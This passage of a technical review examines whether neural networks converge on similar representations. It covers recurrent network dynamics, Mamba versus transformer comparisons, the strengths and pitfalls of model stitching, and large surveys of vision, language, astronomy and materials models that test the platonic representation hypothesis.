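The researchers used existing models, which differed in several ways at once. No image-text model had trained on ImageNet, for example, and every model trained on the larger ImageNet-21k was supervised. The researchers therefore checked their result with six reference models, a ResNet-50 and a large ViT for each of the three objectives. Each reference model's similarities to the self-supervised models were more consistent than its similarities to the other models. This makes architecture and size unlikely explanations, but it does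 not rule out training data. The choice of layer could also explain the result, because the researchers took representations from different places in the three kinds of model, and the layer they used in self-supervised models may be further from the task.

A second check varied only the training data, using two versions of each of four convolutional architectures, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places365, a collection of scenes. Similarities among the Places365 networks were more consistent. The main analysis may therefore have found a small effect of training data only because most of the 64 models had trained on large and varied collections.

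The study also bears directly on the platonic hypothesis, which predicts that good models should resemble each other. On datasets with a single subject, such as flowers or pets, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations. On ImageNet the relationship was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar representations. The researchers suggest that varied images with rich backgrounds can be classified accurately in more than one way.

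### The same dynamics with a different geometry

The most thorough experiment of this kind used recurrent networks. These read a sequence one step at a time and keep a list of activations, called the state, which they update at each step:

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ),

where hₜ is the state at step t, xₜ is the input and F is what the network has learned. Researchers can compare both where the states lie (the geometry) and how one state leads to the next (the dynamics).

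*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) tested every combination of four architectures, two activation functions (the function each unit applies to its total input), three network sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. Training each of the 96 combinations from 30 random starts produced 2,880 networks for each of three tasks.

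One task was to store three bits. The network had three inputs, each usually 0 but occasionally jumping to +1 or −1, and three outputs. Each output had to show the last nonzero value of its corresponding input.

| Step | Inputs | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (+1, −1, +1) | (+1, −1, +1) |
| 2 | (0, 0, 0) | (+1, −1, +1) |
| 3 | (0, 0, −1) | (+1, −1, −1) |
| 4 | (0, −1, 0) | (+1, −1, −1) |

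A typical trained network had eight stable fixed points, one for each of the eight possible memories. A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged while the inputs are 0. It is stable if the network returns to it after a small push. Plotted in three dimensions, the eight points sit roughly at the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points lie between them, and a small push from one of these sends the state towards one corner or another. At step 3 in the table, the input pushes the state out of the corner for (+1, −1, +1), and the state then settles in the neighbouring corner for (+1, −1, −1).

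To compare the dynamics, Maheswaranathan and colleagues nudged each network 100 times from every fixed point and recorded where it ended up. They drew the results as a diagram with arrows between the fixed points, each labeled with the probability of that transition. The diagrams were very similar across all architectures. SVCCA scores, by contrast, clustered the networks by architecture and activation function, and CKA gave similar clusters.

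These networks differed in the way that two underground railway maps can show the same stations and connections but draw them in different places. SVCCA is largely insensitive to stretching, so stretching the cube into a box would not have produced the difference. The corners must have been out of line in a way that no linear map can correct, or the paths between them must have curved differently.

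Some of the agreement comes from the task, since a network needs eight lasting states to keep eight memories apart for a long time. The shared arrangement of unstable points and routes is more informative. The researchers also discarded networks with an unusual number of fixed points, though these were less than 10% of the total.

The dynamics also differed between networks in a task that required adding up one of two noisy signals and ignoring the other. All the networks did this by moving their state along a line of nearly fixed points, but the simplest architecture stored the total along one direction, while the others spread it over many. Networks with the same activation function tended to have similar layouts of fixed points.

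On that task, two trained networks with different activation functions could also score as less similar to each other than a trained network and an untrained one. A similarity score can therefore reflect a network's design more than what the network has learned.

### Language models with and without attention

State-space models such as Mamba are the main alternatives to transformers in language modelling. A transformer can draw directly on any earlier token (a word or part of a word), whereas Mamba compresses the earlier tokens into a state of fixed size.

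*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compared Mamba with Pythia, a transformer of the same size with the same tokenizer. The overall geometry of their activations was very different, with one direction accounting for a large share of the variation in Pythia and a much more even spread in Mamba. Attention seems to cause this difference. In Jamba2, which mixes attention and Mamba layers, each attention layer made one direction more dominant, and the Mamba layers after it gradually reversed this.

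The two models looked much more alike in their local structure. At matching depths, a token's ten nearest neighbours in the two models overlapped heavily. CKA, which Ben-Artzy and Schwartz adjusted to remove the effect of dominant directions, was low for general text but high among sentences about one kind of fact, such as people's occupations. The local agreement appeared after about 4% of Pythia's training, whereas most measures of the model's overall geometry took about 25% to settle. These results fit the Aristotelian hypothesis better than the Platonic one.

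Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, compared Mamba with four transformers from different developers. They ran two sets of short texts through the models and counted how often a text had the same nearest neighbour in the final layers of two models.

| Models compared | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Two transformers | 0.388 | 0.474 |
| Mamba and a transformer | 0.230 | 0.306 |
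| Chance | 0.006 | 0.006 |

Every pair that included Mamba had a lower similarity score than every pair of transformers. The gap almost disappeared three quarters of the way through the models, but it widened in the last layer, where three of the transformers reorganised their representations in a similar way and Mamba did not. The gap also depended on the method: when Gabriel and colleagues fitted a linear map from one model to another, the best match was between Mamba and a transformer. The five models also had different training data, so the differences cannot be attributed to architecture alone.

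Fewer studies vary the training objective. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) examines diffusion language models, which learn to restore a whole damaged passage instead of predicting the next word. It compares successive layers within each model rather than one model with another. In LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch, the first 13 layers changed the representation very little. Qwen2.5, which predicts the next word, had no such run of layers.

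Dream-7B's developers started from Qwen2.5's weights and then trained it as a diffusion model. Its representational pattern stayed close to Qwen2.5's, so the effects of a model's initial weights can persist after its training objective changes. The differences between LLaDA and Qwen2.5 are harder to attribute to the objective because the two models also differ in data and training recipe, and Goel and colleagues knew of no other diffusion model of LLaDA's size trained from scratch.

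The evidence on optimisers, the rules that turn errors into weight changes, is mostly theoretical. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) analyses a simplified problem in which representations vary along only two directions. At the same training loss, the optimiser Muon develops both directions more evenly than Adam or plain gradient descent. Two networks could therefore reach the same training loss with different representations solely because they used different optimisers.

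### What these experiments can show about cause

If networks differ in only one design choice, and their representations differ by more than those of repeated runs, that choice probably caused the difference. Similarity is harder to explain because it could come from anything the networks have in common. Grigg and colleagues found similar middle-layer representations in networks trained with different objectives, but the networks shared an architecture and a training set, and either could account for the similarity.

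The effect of one choice can also depend on another. The early layers of ViTs resembled those of convolutional networks more when the ViTs had enough training data, and the block structure appeared only in networks that were large relative to their training set. An experiment at a single setting would miss these interactions. Maheswaranathan and colleagues avoided the problem by training networks with every combination of choices, but their networks had at most 256 units, and doing the same with large language models would be extremely expensive.

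It is also unclear how much a change in a similarity score matters. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes language models trained to have low CKA with each other. Their scores fell, but their outputs remained very similar. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the sense in which differently trained models learn similar representations is still an open problem, largely because researchers have not agreed on a measure.

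Every network in these experiments learned by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces error, so the results cannot show whether another learning rule would lead to the same representations. People also designed all the architectures. Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested four standard recurrent architectures, though they mention that automated searches were already producing new ones in 2019.

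## Model stitching: joining half of one network to half of another

CKA and similar scores compare the geometry of two representations, but they do not show whether one network could use the other's representation. Model stitching, which Bansal and colleagues used to test the Anna Karenina scenario, checks this directly. It has produced some of the best-known evidence for convergence and some of the clearest examples of a similarity test giving the wrong result.

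### How to stitch two networks

Suppose networks A and B both classify photographs. The researcher freezes them, so that their weights cannot change, and cuts each one after a chosen layer ℓ. The early layers of A (the sender) feed into a small new joining layer, which feeds into the later layers of B (the receiver). The researcher then trains only the joining layer, usually on the original task with the correct labels, and measures the joined network's error on new photographs. The stitching penalty is the difference between this error and that of the intact receiver:

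penalty = minₛ L(B₍>ℓ₎ ∘ s ∘ A₍≤ℓ₎) − L(B).

L is the loss or error rate, A₍≤ℓ₎ is the part of A before the cut, B₍>ℓ₎ is the part of B after it, and s is the best joining layer of the permitted kind. If B alone misclassifies 5% of photographs and the joined network misclassifies 7%, the penalty is 2 percentage points. If the penalty is negative, the joined network performs better than B alone.

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). They replaced the early layers of AlexNet, a convolutional network with an error rate of 43% on ImageNet, with those of another network. Without a trained joining layer, the error rose above 99%. With a trained joining layer after the first convolutional layer, the error returned to 43%, even when the other network had been trained on photographs of places instead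 of ImageNet. When they joined the networks after the fifth convolutional layer, the error was 50% if the other network had been trained on ImageNet and 65% if it had been trained on places. They concluded that early layers are generic and later ones are more specific to the task.

### Why the joining layer has to be weak

A powerful joining layer could do much of the classification itself, and a low penalty would then reveal little about the sender. Bansal and colleagues therefore use a linear layer. In convolutional networks it computes the same weighted sums at every position in the image, so it can recombine features but cannot move information between positions. In transformers it applies the same linear map to every token. They also tried retraining all of the receiver's later layers, but this could fail to distinguish a trained sender from a random one.

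A sender with random, untrained weights is also a useful control. If the joining layer could solve the task from almost any input, the penalty would be low for this sender too. Bansal and colleagues found a high penalty, especially when they cut the networks at later layers. But Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that some random senders worked well when the cut was near the input, probably because the joining layer can undo the effect of one or two random layers. A successful stitch very early in a network is therefore weak evidence of convergence.

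### Networks that fit together

Two groups independently revived stitching in 2021. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) joined pairs of convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They tried three architectures and different optimisers, and every pair they tried could be stitched successfully. The worst case, a cut after the first convolutional layer of a ResNet-20, kept 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Wider networks could be stitched together with better results.

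Bansal and colleagues varied more than the random start. Their results often disagreed with CKA:

| How the sender differs from the receiver | Result of stitching | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Different random start | Penalty of up to 3% | Varies, can be 0 |
| Trained without labels | Penalty of up to 5% | 0.35 to 0.9 |
| More data, longer training or greater width | Joined network does better than the receiver | Can be 0 for data and 0.7 for width |

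To compare random starts, Bansal and colleagues trained two networks of each architecture on CIFAR-10 and joined them at a range of layers. The architectures included ResNets of different widths and depths, a plain convolutional network and a vision transformer. The penalty stayed low at every cut, and networks trained on entirely separate sets of images gave similar results. They call this property stitching connectivity and conjecture that it holds for almost all pairs of networks trained in the same way.

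They then joined ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet without labels, by SimCLR and two other methods, to a ResNet-50 trained with labels. These also fitted at every layer. This is compatible with the finding by Grigg and colleagues that supervised and SimCLR networks diverge in their last blocks, because representations can differ in geometry and still be usable by the same later layers. In a smaller version of the experiment on CIFAR-10, the penalty never exceeded 3%, although CKA was as low as 0.35 at some layers.

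Bansal and colleagues also trained some networks only to tell animals from objects, and others on partly random labels. When joined to a network trained on the ordinary ten classes, the first half of these networks' layers worked as well as that network's own. This was not true of a network trained entirely on random labels.

Replacing a weaker network's early layers with those of a better network improved the weaker one. For example, a network trained on 10,000 images improved when it received early layers from a network trained on 25,000. Early layers from a network trained for longer had a similar effect. Early layers from wide networks improved narrow networks, but not the reverse. These improvements were not guaranteed, because a network trained on more data could have learned features that the weaker network's later layers could not use.

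The amount of data mattered most in the middle layers. Bansal and colleagues used this finding to train a network in two stages. They trained the first three and last three layers on only 5,000 images, froze them, and trained the rest on the full dataset. The resulting network's accuracy was within 2% of a normally trained network's.

### The case for stitching over CKA

Bansal and colleagues argue that stitching measures something more relevant than CKA does. If someone added 1,000 random numbers to every activation vector, CKA would fall, even though the network would have lost no information. A joining layer can discard the extra numbers, so they need not affect stitching.

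CKA can also miss changes that damage a network. Shuffling the positions in an image layer destroys the spatial layout that later layers rely on, but it does not change CKA because it is a kind of rotation. The stitching penalty would rise, because a joining layer that treats every position separately cannot undo the shuffle. Stitching can also show that one representation works better than another, while CKA can only show that they differ. Its results are easier to interpret too, since a penalty of 3% is clearer than a CKA of 0.8.

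Like Davari and colleagues, Csiszárik and colleagues deliberately lowered CKA with essentially no change in accuracy, in their case by training a layer that joined a network to itself. CKA fell below 0.7, whereas successful stitches between different ResNets averaged 0.92.

Model stitching requires training for every comparison, and the result depends on the task. Joining different architectures also requires choosing the joining layer carefully. Bansal and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by joining networks of the same architecture, so their results provide little evidence about whether a network with an unfamiliar design could be joined successfully.

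### Late layers in early positions

If low penalties meant that two layers had similar representations, each layer should work best when joined to layers near its counterpart in the other network, and poorly elsewhere. Hernandez and colleagues tested this with 16 small ResNets of 10 to 18 layers, all over 90% accurate on CIFAR-10. For every ordered pair of architectures, they joined each block of the sender to each block of the receiver.

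The joined network was accurate whenever the sender's layer was at least as far through its own network, proportionally, as the cut in the receiver. Even the output of a layer near the end of the sender could be fed in near the start of the receiver, which would still classify the image correctly. The same pattern appeared between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest two explanations. Late layers may keep enough information, at least about the class, for the joining layer to pass on. Or the joining layer may be "hacking" the receiver by producing activations that trigger the right label but look nothing like those the receiver normally processes. To test this, they trained other joining layers to reproduce the receiver's normal activations and compared the two kinds of output. The differences suggested hacking but were too small and inconsistent to be conclusive.

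Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence. They trained a detector for each layer to recognise activations unlike those ordinary images produce there. In most cases, the detectors could tell the joined network's activations from normal ones almost perfectly, even when the joined network was highly accurate. This sometimes happened even when they joined a layer to itself with a joining layer that initially left the activations unchanged. Training on the labels had pushed the joining layer towards producing abnormal activations.

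### Colours, noise and birdsong

A more serious problem is that networks can fit together even when they have learned about different things. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) used a sender that had learned to name the colour of plain images with no digits in them. The receiver had learned to read greyscale handwritten digits with 99.0% accuracy. They labelled each colour with a digit and trained the joining layer on the plain coloured images. The joined network was 100% accurate on these images at every cut.

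They also made stitching work without a sending network. They drew ten random vectors, one per class, and made 6,000 noisy copies of each. The joining layer could connect these clusters to a digit classifier with no loss of accuracy. When the receiving network was an ImageNet classifier that was 76.1% accurate on its own task, accuracy on the clustered noise was under 5% at the two earliest cuts, 96.6% at the next and 100% after that.

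Stitching was less broadly successful in the birdsong experiment. Smith and colleagues joined a network trained on ImageNet to one that identified ten bird species from images of the sound frequencies in their songs. The birdsong network was 78.0% accurate on its own task. The joined network was tested on ten classes of ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy was 88.4% when the cut was just before the final classifier, but only 15.4% at the earliest cut.

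These results make sense if the joining layer needs only separable clusters. Suppose a layer has two units. A colour network places red images near (1, 0) and green images near (0, 1), while a digit network places zeros near (5, 2) and ones near (−1, 4). The linear map

(x, y) → (5x − y, 2x + 4y)

moves the red cluster to where the zeros were and the green cluster to where the ones were. The digit network then labels every red image "0" and every green image "1". It would be just as easy to swap the labels.

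Smith and colleagues did something similar with a real digit classifier, joining it to itself and training the joining layer to shift every label by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. This worked at several cuts, especially late ones. They also spread out the random clusters more, and accuracy fell as the clusters became harder to separate.

Testing a random sender shows that the joining layer cannot create clusters by itself, but it does not guard against this problem, because a trained sender may have formed its clusters using different information from the receiver. Almudévar and Ortega show that functional similarity requires a good joining layer in each direction, because success from A to B shows only that A has the task information that B has. Even success in both directions does not fully solve the problem. If every 0 in a dataset is on a red background and every 1 is on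 a green one, a network that uses colour and one that uses shape both have all the information needed to predict the label. They would count as similar on that dataset but give different predictions for a 1 on a red background.

Smith and colleagues also dispute the claim that stitching can show which of two representations is better. Joining a colour network to a digit network gave higher accuracy than the digit network alone, but at some layers the reverse join also outperformed the colour network alone. The two representations cannot each be better than the other. Joining the digit network to itself also raised its accuracy, so the joining layer does some useful processing of its own. The width experiment by Bansal and colleagues is less vulnerable to this objection because the improvement occurred in only one direction.

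None of this shows that the networks in the 2021 experiments had learned different things. In their most striking examples, Smith and colleagues trained the joining layer on a task the receiver had never learned, whereas the earlier studies used the receiver's own task. The cluster explanation is also most convincing for late layers, where classifiers have already separated the classes. It is weaker for middle layers, where random senders fail and the classes in ordinary photographs still overlap, so successful stitches there are better evidence of shared features. Even so, we cannot tell from a low penalty alone whether two networks use the same information.

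### Matching the activations directly

One remedy is to train the joining layer without labels. In direct matching, the layer learns to transform the sender's activations so that they are as close as possible to the receiver's own activations for the same image. If the layer is linear, this is an ordinary least-squares problem. Researchers also use such maps to move tools between models. Some other methods join networks without training a layer.

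Balogh and Jelasity compared this with training on labels, using the layer-matching test from Kornblith and colleagues. They added an easier version, in which each layer only has to be most similar to itself within one network. They used ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers.

| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Different networks, ResNet | Different networks, transformer |
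|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching trained on labels | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Random guess | 12.5% | 8% | 12.5% | 8% |

When stitching was trained on labels, a layer often scored as more similar to some other layer than to itself, which never happened with direct matching. Where direct matching gave high accuracy, the detectors also classified the activations as normal. Between different transformers, however, direct matching scored by accuracy was barely better than guessing.

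Direct matching can also be too strict, because it penalises differences in directions that the receiver's later layers ignore. In experiments by Csiszárik and colleagues, direct matching worked fairly well at many layers, but its accuracy collapsed at several where training on labels succeeded. When a stitch trained on labels fails, Balogh and Jelasity still take that as evidence that the two representations differ, but this is doubtful because the training may have missed a good solution.

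In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched together two large vision transformers, DINOv2, which had trained on images alone, and SigLIP2, which had trained on images with text. They joined DINOv2's first two layers to the rest of SigLIP2 and trained the joining layer to classify satellite images. The joined network reached only 25.1% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for a linear classifier on top of the intact SigLIP2. The joining layer was hard to train because the error signal had to pass back through more than 20 frozen layers.

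Matching activations at the cut avoided this difficulty, but small mismatches there could grow into large ones by the final layer. Mai and colleagues therefore trained the joining layer first to reproduce SigLIP2's final activations and then on the labels. Accuracy rose to 51.7%. The networks had not changed, so most of the original failure came from the training method.

When the models were cut at later layers, the joined network did better than either model alone. Mai and colleagues checked whether the joining layer was responsible by inserting an identical layer into each model by itself, and the joined networks still did better. The researchers take this as evidence that the models have complementary strengths, which also implies that the models had not learned exactly the same things. However, their joining layer was nonlinear, so a successful stitch is weaker evidence of similarity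 than it would be with a linear layer.

### Testing what each network ignores

Direct matching can still give high similarity between networks that use different information. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) trained a sender on CIFAR-10 images in which the colour of one added pixel revealed the class. This sender did little better than chance on normal images. They joined it to a receiver trained on normal images and tested several ways of training the joining layer, including direct matching. With images that contained the extra pixel, every method gave high similarity in late layers.

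Their solution, invariance-aware stitching, also tests whether the two networks are insensitive to the same differences between images. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's activations at the cut are almost the same as for the original, even if the two images look nothing alike. They then train the joining layer on these artificial images to reproduce the receiver's own responses to them, and test the joined network on ordinary images.

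If the sender recognises a cat only by the coloured pixel, its artificial "cat" may be little more than noise with the right pixel. The receiver will respond to that image very differently from how it responds to a real cat, so the joining layer learns a mapping that fails on the test images. If both networks rely on the same features, the artificial image also resembles a cat to the receiver, and the mapping works. Training on the original labels instead of the receiver's responses would hide this difference, because the label is still "cat" and the sender's activations have hardly changed.

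Athanasiadis and colleagues measured how closely the joined network's predictions agreed with the intact receiver's. With the sender that relied on the pixel, agreement soon fell to chance as the cut moved deeper. It fell less sharply for a sender first trained without labels, and least sharply for one that differed from the receiver only in its random start. The method also greatly reduced how much the joining layer exploited added pixels that neither network had seen in training. The main results held for other architectures and for larger images.

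The results somewhat weaken the case for convergence. Under the stricter test, networks with different random starts were less interchangeable than ordinary stitching suggests, and changing the training method reduced agreement further. Agreement was higher between networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to cause mistakes. Ordinary networks seem to differ in what they ignore, and this kind of training may reduce those differences.

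Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent measure of true functional similarity to check their method against. No version of the method was best for every architecture, and the versions that found the most agreement in transformers were also more prone to exploiting unseen cues. They tested only image classifiers.

### Swapping only the part that matters

Ordinary stitching replaces the receiver's entire activation vector. The joining layer therefore has to find only one adequate vector for each output, and it can use information from the sender that the sender never uses. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) proposes a stricter test that exchanges only the part of the activations that controls behaviour.

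The method learns a rotation (with a change of scale) for each network that gathers the relevant information into a few shared dimensions. It copies those dimensions from the sender, keeps the receiver's own values for the rest, and rotates the result back:

h_new = Q_B⁻¹[(I − D) Q_B h_B + D Q_A h_A].

Here h_A and h_B are activation vectors from the sender and receiver, Q_A and Q_B are the learned maps, I leaves a vector unchanged, and D selects the shared dimensions. This form of the equation assumes the two layers are the same size. Grant also swaps activations in the opposite direction and between different inputs to the same network, and reports the worst result.

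Most of the experiments used small networks that count. A network reads a sequence of symbols and must then produce the same number of response symbols. If the sender has counted three symbols and the receiver has counted five, the receiver should respond after a successful swap as if it had counted three.

Swaps worked well between recurrent networks with different random initializations, but poorly between a recurrent network and a transformer. The recurrent network carries the count forward in its state, while the transformer recomputes it at each step, so changing the transformer's activations at one step does not have the same effect. CKA and RSA scores were higher than this difference would suggest. Ordinary stitching between recurrent networks was almost perfect even when the joining layer could pass on only two dimensions, while Grant's method needed about four.

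Recurrent networks trained on different counting tasks, one of which required rounding the count to the nearest multiple of three, also encoded numbers differently. Each network represented the count in a form that could be changed experimentally, but transferring the count between networks worked less well than changing it within a single network.

Grant also tried the method on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, after fine-tuning some copies to be toxic and others to be non-toxic. Swaps worked better between two toxic copies than between a toxic and a non-toxic one, but swaps between two non-toxic copies did not work significantly better than these mixed swaps. The dimensions the method selects may still include some irrelevant activity. Apart from this language model, Grant tested the method only on small networks with simple tasks.

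## Surveys of pretrained models: does similarity grow with capability?

Stitching compares a few pairs of networks at a time, but the platonic hypothesis predicts a trend across many models, with representations becoming more alike as models become more capable. To test this, researchers measure the capability of many pretrained models and check whether the more capable ones have more similar representations. They can include models far too expensive to train for an experiment, but they can't control how the models differ.

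### Strong vision models and weak ones

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models. They measured capability with VTAB, a set of 19 image classification tasks, by training a linear classifier on each model's representations. They counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best accuracy that any of the 78 achieved. They grouped the models by number of tasks solved and computed the average neighbour overlap within each group, using ten neighbours among 1,000 photographs from Places365.

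The models that solved the most tasks had the most similar representations, while weak models differed much more from one another. But the sample was lopsided, with 17 vision transformers and 61 ResNets. Of the ResNets, 49 had the same architecture and objective but were trained on different images, some on ordinary photographs and others on synthetic pictures. The weak models may well have been the ones trained on odd images, each on a different set, in which case the training images could explain both the weak performance and the dissimilarity.

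### Comparing a text model with an image model

The better-known survey by Huh and colleagues compares language models with vision models. A language model cannot process a photograph, so the comparison needs paired inputs, in this case 1,024 images from Wikipedia, xᵢ, with their captions, yᵢ. Each model measures how close its own inputs are to one another:

K_img(i, j) = ⟨f_img(xᵢ), f_img(xⱼ)⟩

K_text(i, j) = ⟨f_text(yᵢ), f_text(yⱼ)⟩

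Here f is a model's representation and ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. Suppose pair 1 is a photograph of a dog on a beach and its caption. The vision model gives the ten images closest to the photograph, and the language model gives the ten captions closest to the caption. If only pairs 7 and 52 are on both lists, the overlap for pair 1 is 0.2. Two unrelated representations would have an average overlap of about 0.01 (10 / 1,023) over all the pairs.

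Nobody knew in advance which layers would match, so Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. They averaged the language model's activations over all tokens in a caption because the last token alone gave no strong signal.

The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Their overlap with the vision models increased roughly linearly with how well they predicted web text. Better vision models also overlapped more with the language models. CLIP, a vision model trained to match images with text, overlapped most, but its overlap fell after further training on image labels. Language models that overlapped more with the vision model DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

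The trend depended on the similarity score. With CKA it was very weak, even between models of the same modality, and it became clearer as the score used fewer neighbours. Huh and colleagues argue that CKA is too strict because it also compares distances between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, where agreement between models hardly matters. That is a fair reason to prefer neighbour overlap, but the result then fits the weaker Aristotelian hypothesis as well as the platonic one. Researchers who later re-analysed the trend dispute how much of it remains after correcting for chance and sample size.

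### How high is 0.16?

The highest overlap in this survey was 0.16, so a photograph and its caption shared fewer than two of their ten neighbours on average. This is well above chance but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether a score of 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

One possible cause is that captions leave out most of what is in a picture. In a test of this idea, a language model shortened very detailed image descriptions to various lengths. Overlap increased with caption length.

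Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Reflections*, found a larger effect with video. They tested 121 vision and language models on 1,024 clips of about ten seconds, each with ten captions by different people. With one frame and one caption, the best score was about 0.21. Going from one caption to ten raised scores by 60% on average, and with more frames as well they approached 0.4. For each pair of models, a simple formula fitted the scores closely:

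score = S∞ − (C_f · n_f^(−α) + C_c · n_c^(−β))

Here n_f is the number of frames, n_c is the number of captions, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. S∞ is the score the formula approaches with unlimited frames and captions. It was about 0.41 for VideoMAEv2, a video model trained without text, and 0.37 for DINOv2. Sparse inputs therefore explain a good part of the low scores, but even the estimated limits are far below 1.

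But 0.16 may be better judged against the score for two models of the same modality than against the maximum of 1. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that two vision models, or two language models, reach only about 0.5 on the Wikipedia pairs, so 0.16 is about a third of the same-modality score. On two datasets with captions that people wrote to describe the images, separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3. This was higher than the overlap between CLIP's image and text representations, although CLIP was trained to match the two.

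Herbst and colleagues also checked whether the capability trend holds for 21 language models, many newer than those in the original survey. They compared each model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to its overlap with DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2.

| Captions | Correlation between MMLU accuracy and overlap |
|---|---|
| Short, machine-written | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Wikipedia | 0.46 |
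| Long, written by people | 0.66 |
| The same long captions, cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

The trend is weak on the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often describe little of the picture. It is stronger on the detailed captions and mostly remains when they are shortened, so a caption's content seems to matter more than its length. The trend also depends on which capability is measured. With the detailed captions, overlap correlated strongly with accuracy on science questions (0.73) but not significantly with accuracy on mathematics problems, unlike in the original survey. Herbst and colleagues suggest that mathematics depends less on the kind of knowledge that images convey.

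Two models can also have similar representations when one or both fail to capture something, such as the order of events. Zhu and colleagues gave language models captions such as "A red circle appears after a blue circle". The closest caption in the models' representations was usually "A blue circle appears after a red circle", which describes the opposite order, rather than "A blue circle appears before a red circle", which means the same thing. With real videos, listing a caption's events in the wrong order only slightly reduced the overlap between video and text representations. Among video models trained without text, those with higher overlap tended to be better at recognising actions and estimating depth, but the link was weak for tracking individual points. Models built to generate video had little overlap with text.

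### Galaxies

Astronomy offers an unusually direct test of whether models converge on reality, because different instruments observe the same galaxy and astronomers have separate estimates of its physical properties. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) tested 11 families of models with 15 million to 28 billion parameters. Only two families had been trained mainly on astronomical data. They trained linear probes to predict each galaxy's mass in stars, its rate of star formation relative to that mass, and its redshift, the stretching of its light that indicates distance. Larger models generally gave better predictions.

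Models that were better at physics also had more similar representations. The rank correlation between overlap and performance was 0.68 to 0.72 for neighbouring sizes within a family and 0.43 to 0.46 across families. CKA showed no significant trend in either case. Overlap between representations of galaxy images and of spectra, which record brightness at each wavelength, also rose with performance. Images and spectra share almost no low-level patterns, so this overlap could not have come just from similarities in the raw inputs.

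Size predicted overlap less reliably. When Borrell and colleagues compared smaller and larger models in the same family, overlap increased with size in 60 of 96 cases, but in only 9 of 27 for DINOv3. The smaller DINOv3 models were trained to imitate one very large model, and as their size increased they became more similar to that model and less similar to the other families. PaliGemma, a vision-language model, was another exception. Its larger versions have a bigger language component but the same vision encoder, and the largest was worse at physics than the smaller ones. The researchers left DINOv3 out of their later tests, so the correlations above exclude the clearest counterexample.

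A follow-up by some of the same researchers found less support for the capability trend. In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) examined every layer of 36 models, comparing each model's representations of the same galaxies as seen by different instruments. All 139 comparisons showed more overlap than chance at some layer. But once they accounted for model family and layer width, larger models did not show more overlap than smaller ones.

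They also trained probes to predict redshift from a model's representations of one telescope's images, then applied them to its representations of the same galaxies from another telescope. The probes explained about half of the variation in redshift on the first telescope's images, but on the second's, every probe did worse than guessing the average. A model can thus place the same galaxies near each other in both sets of images while encoding their redshift differently.

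### Molecules, materials and simulated environments

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take a molecule as a string of text, and others take the 3D positions of its atoms. The two kinds represented small molecules in clearly related ways, as measured by a version of CKA that counts only near neighbours. Among models that predict a material's energy, the more accurate ones had representations more similar to those of UMA, the most accurate model.

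This pattern could come from shared training data rather than from convergence with capability. The test materials came from OMat24, which UMA and many of the other models had trained on. That could make those models both accurate on the test and similar to UMA. Models with different architectures trained on the same dataset were more similar than models with the same architecture trained on different datasets. MACE-OFF, which was trained on small molecules and models them accurately, also had a representation unlike those of the other accurate models, most of which had trained on materials.

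On large molecules unlike anything in most models' training data, nearly all the models made poor predictions. Their representations were more alike overall than on familiar materials, although their close neighbours matched less well. The representations now grouped by architecture instead of training data. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models had all lost much the same information, so high similarity can indicate shared failure.

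World models are networks that predict how an environment will change after an action. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) built them from seven existing vision encoders: four sizes of DINOv2, two other transformers (SigLIP and MAE) and a ResNet. They froze each encoder and trained a new transformer on top of it to predict the encoder's next output in five simulated tasks, such as crossing a maze or pushing an object. They compared the other predictors with the one built on the smallest DINOv2, which planned best on average.

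During training, the SigLIP and MAE predictors became more similar to this reference in most tasks, but the ResNet predictor did not. Overlap usually dropped after the first pass through the data and often recovered by the tenth, so the predictors had not simply inherited their encoders' similarity. Training for up to 50 passes did not keep raising the overlap.

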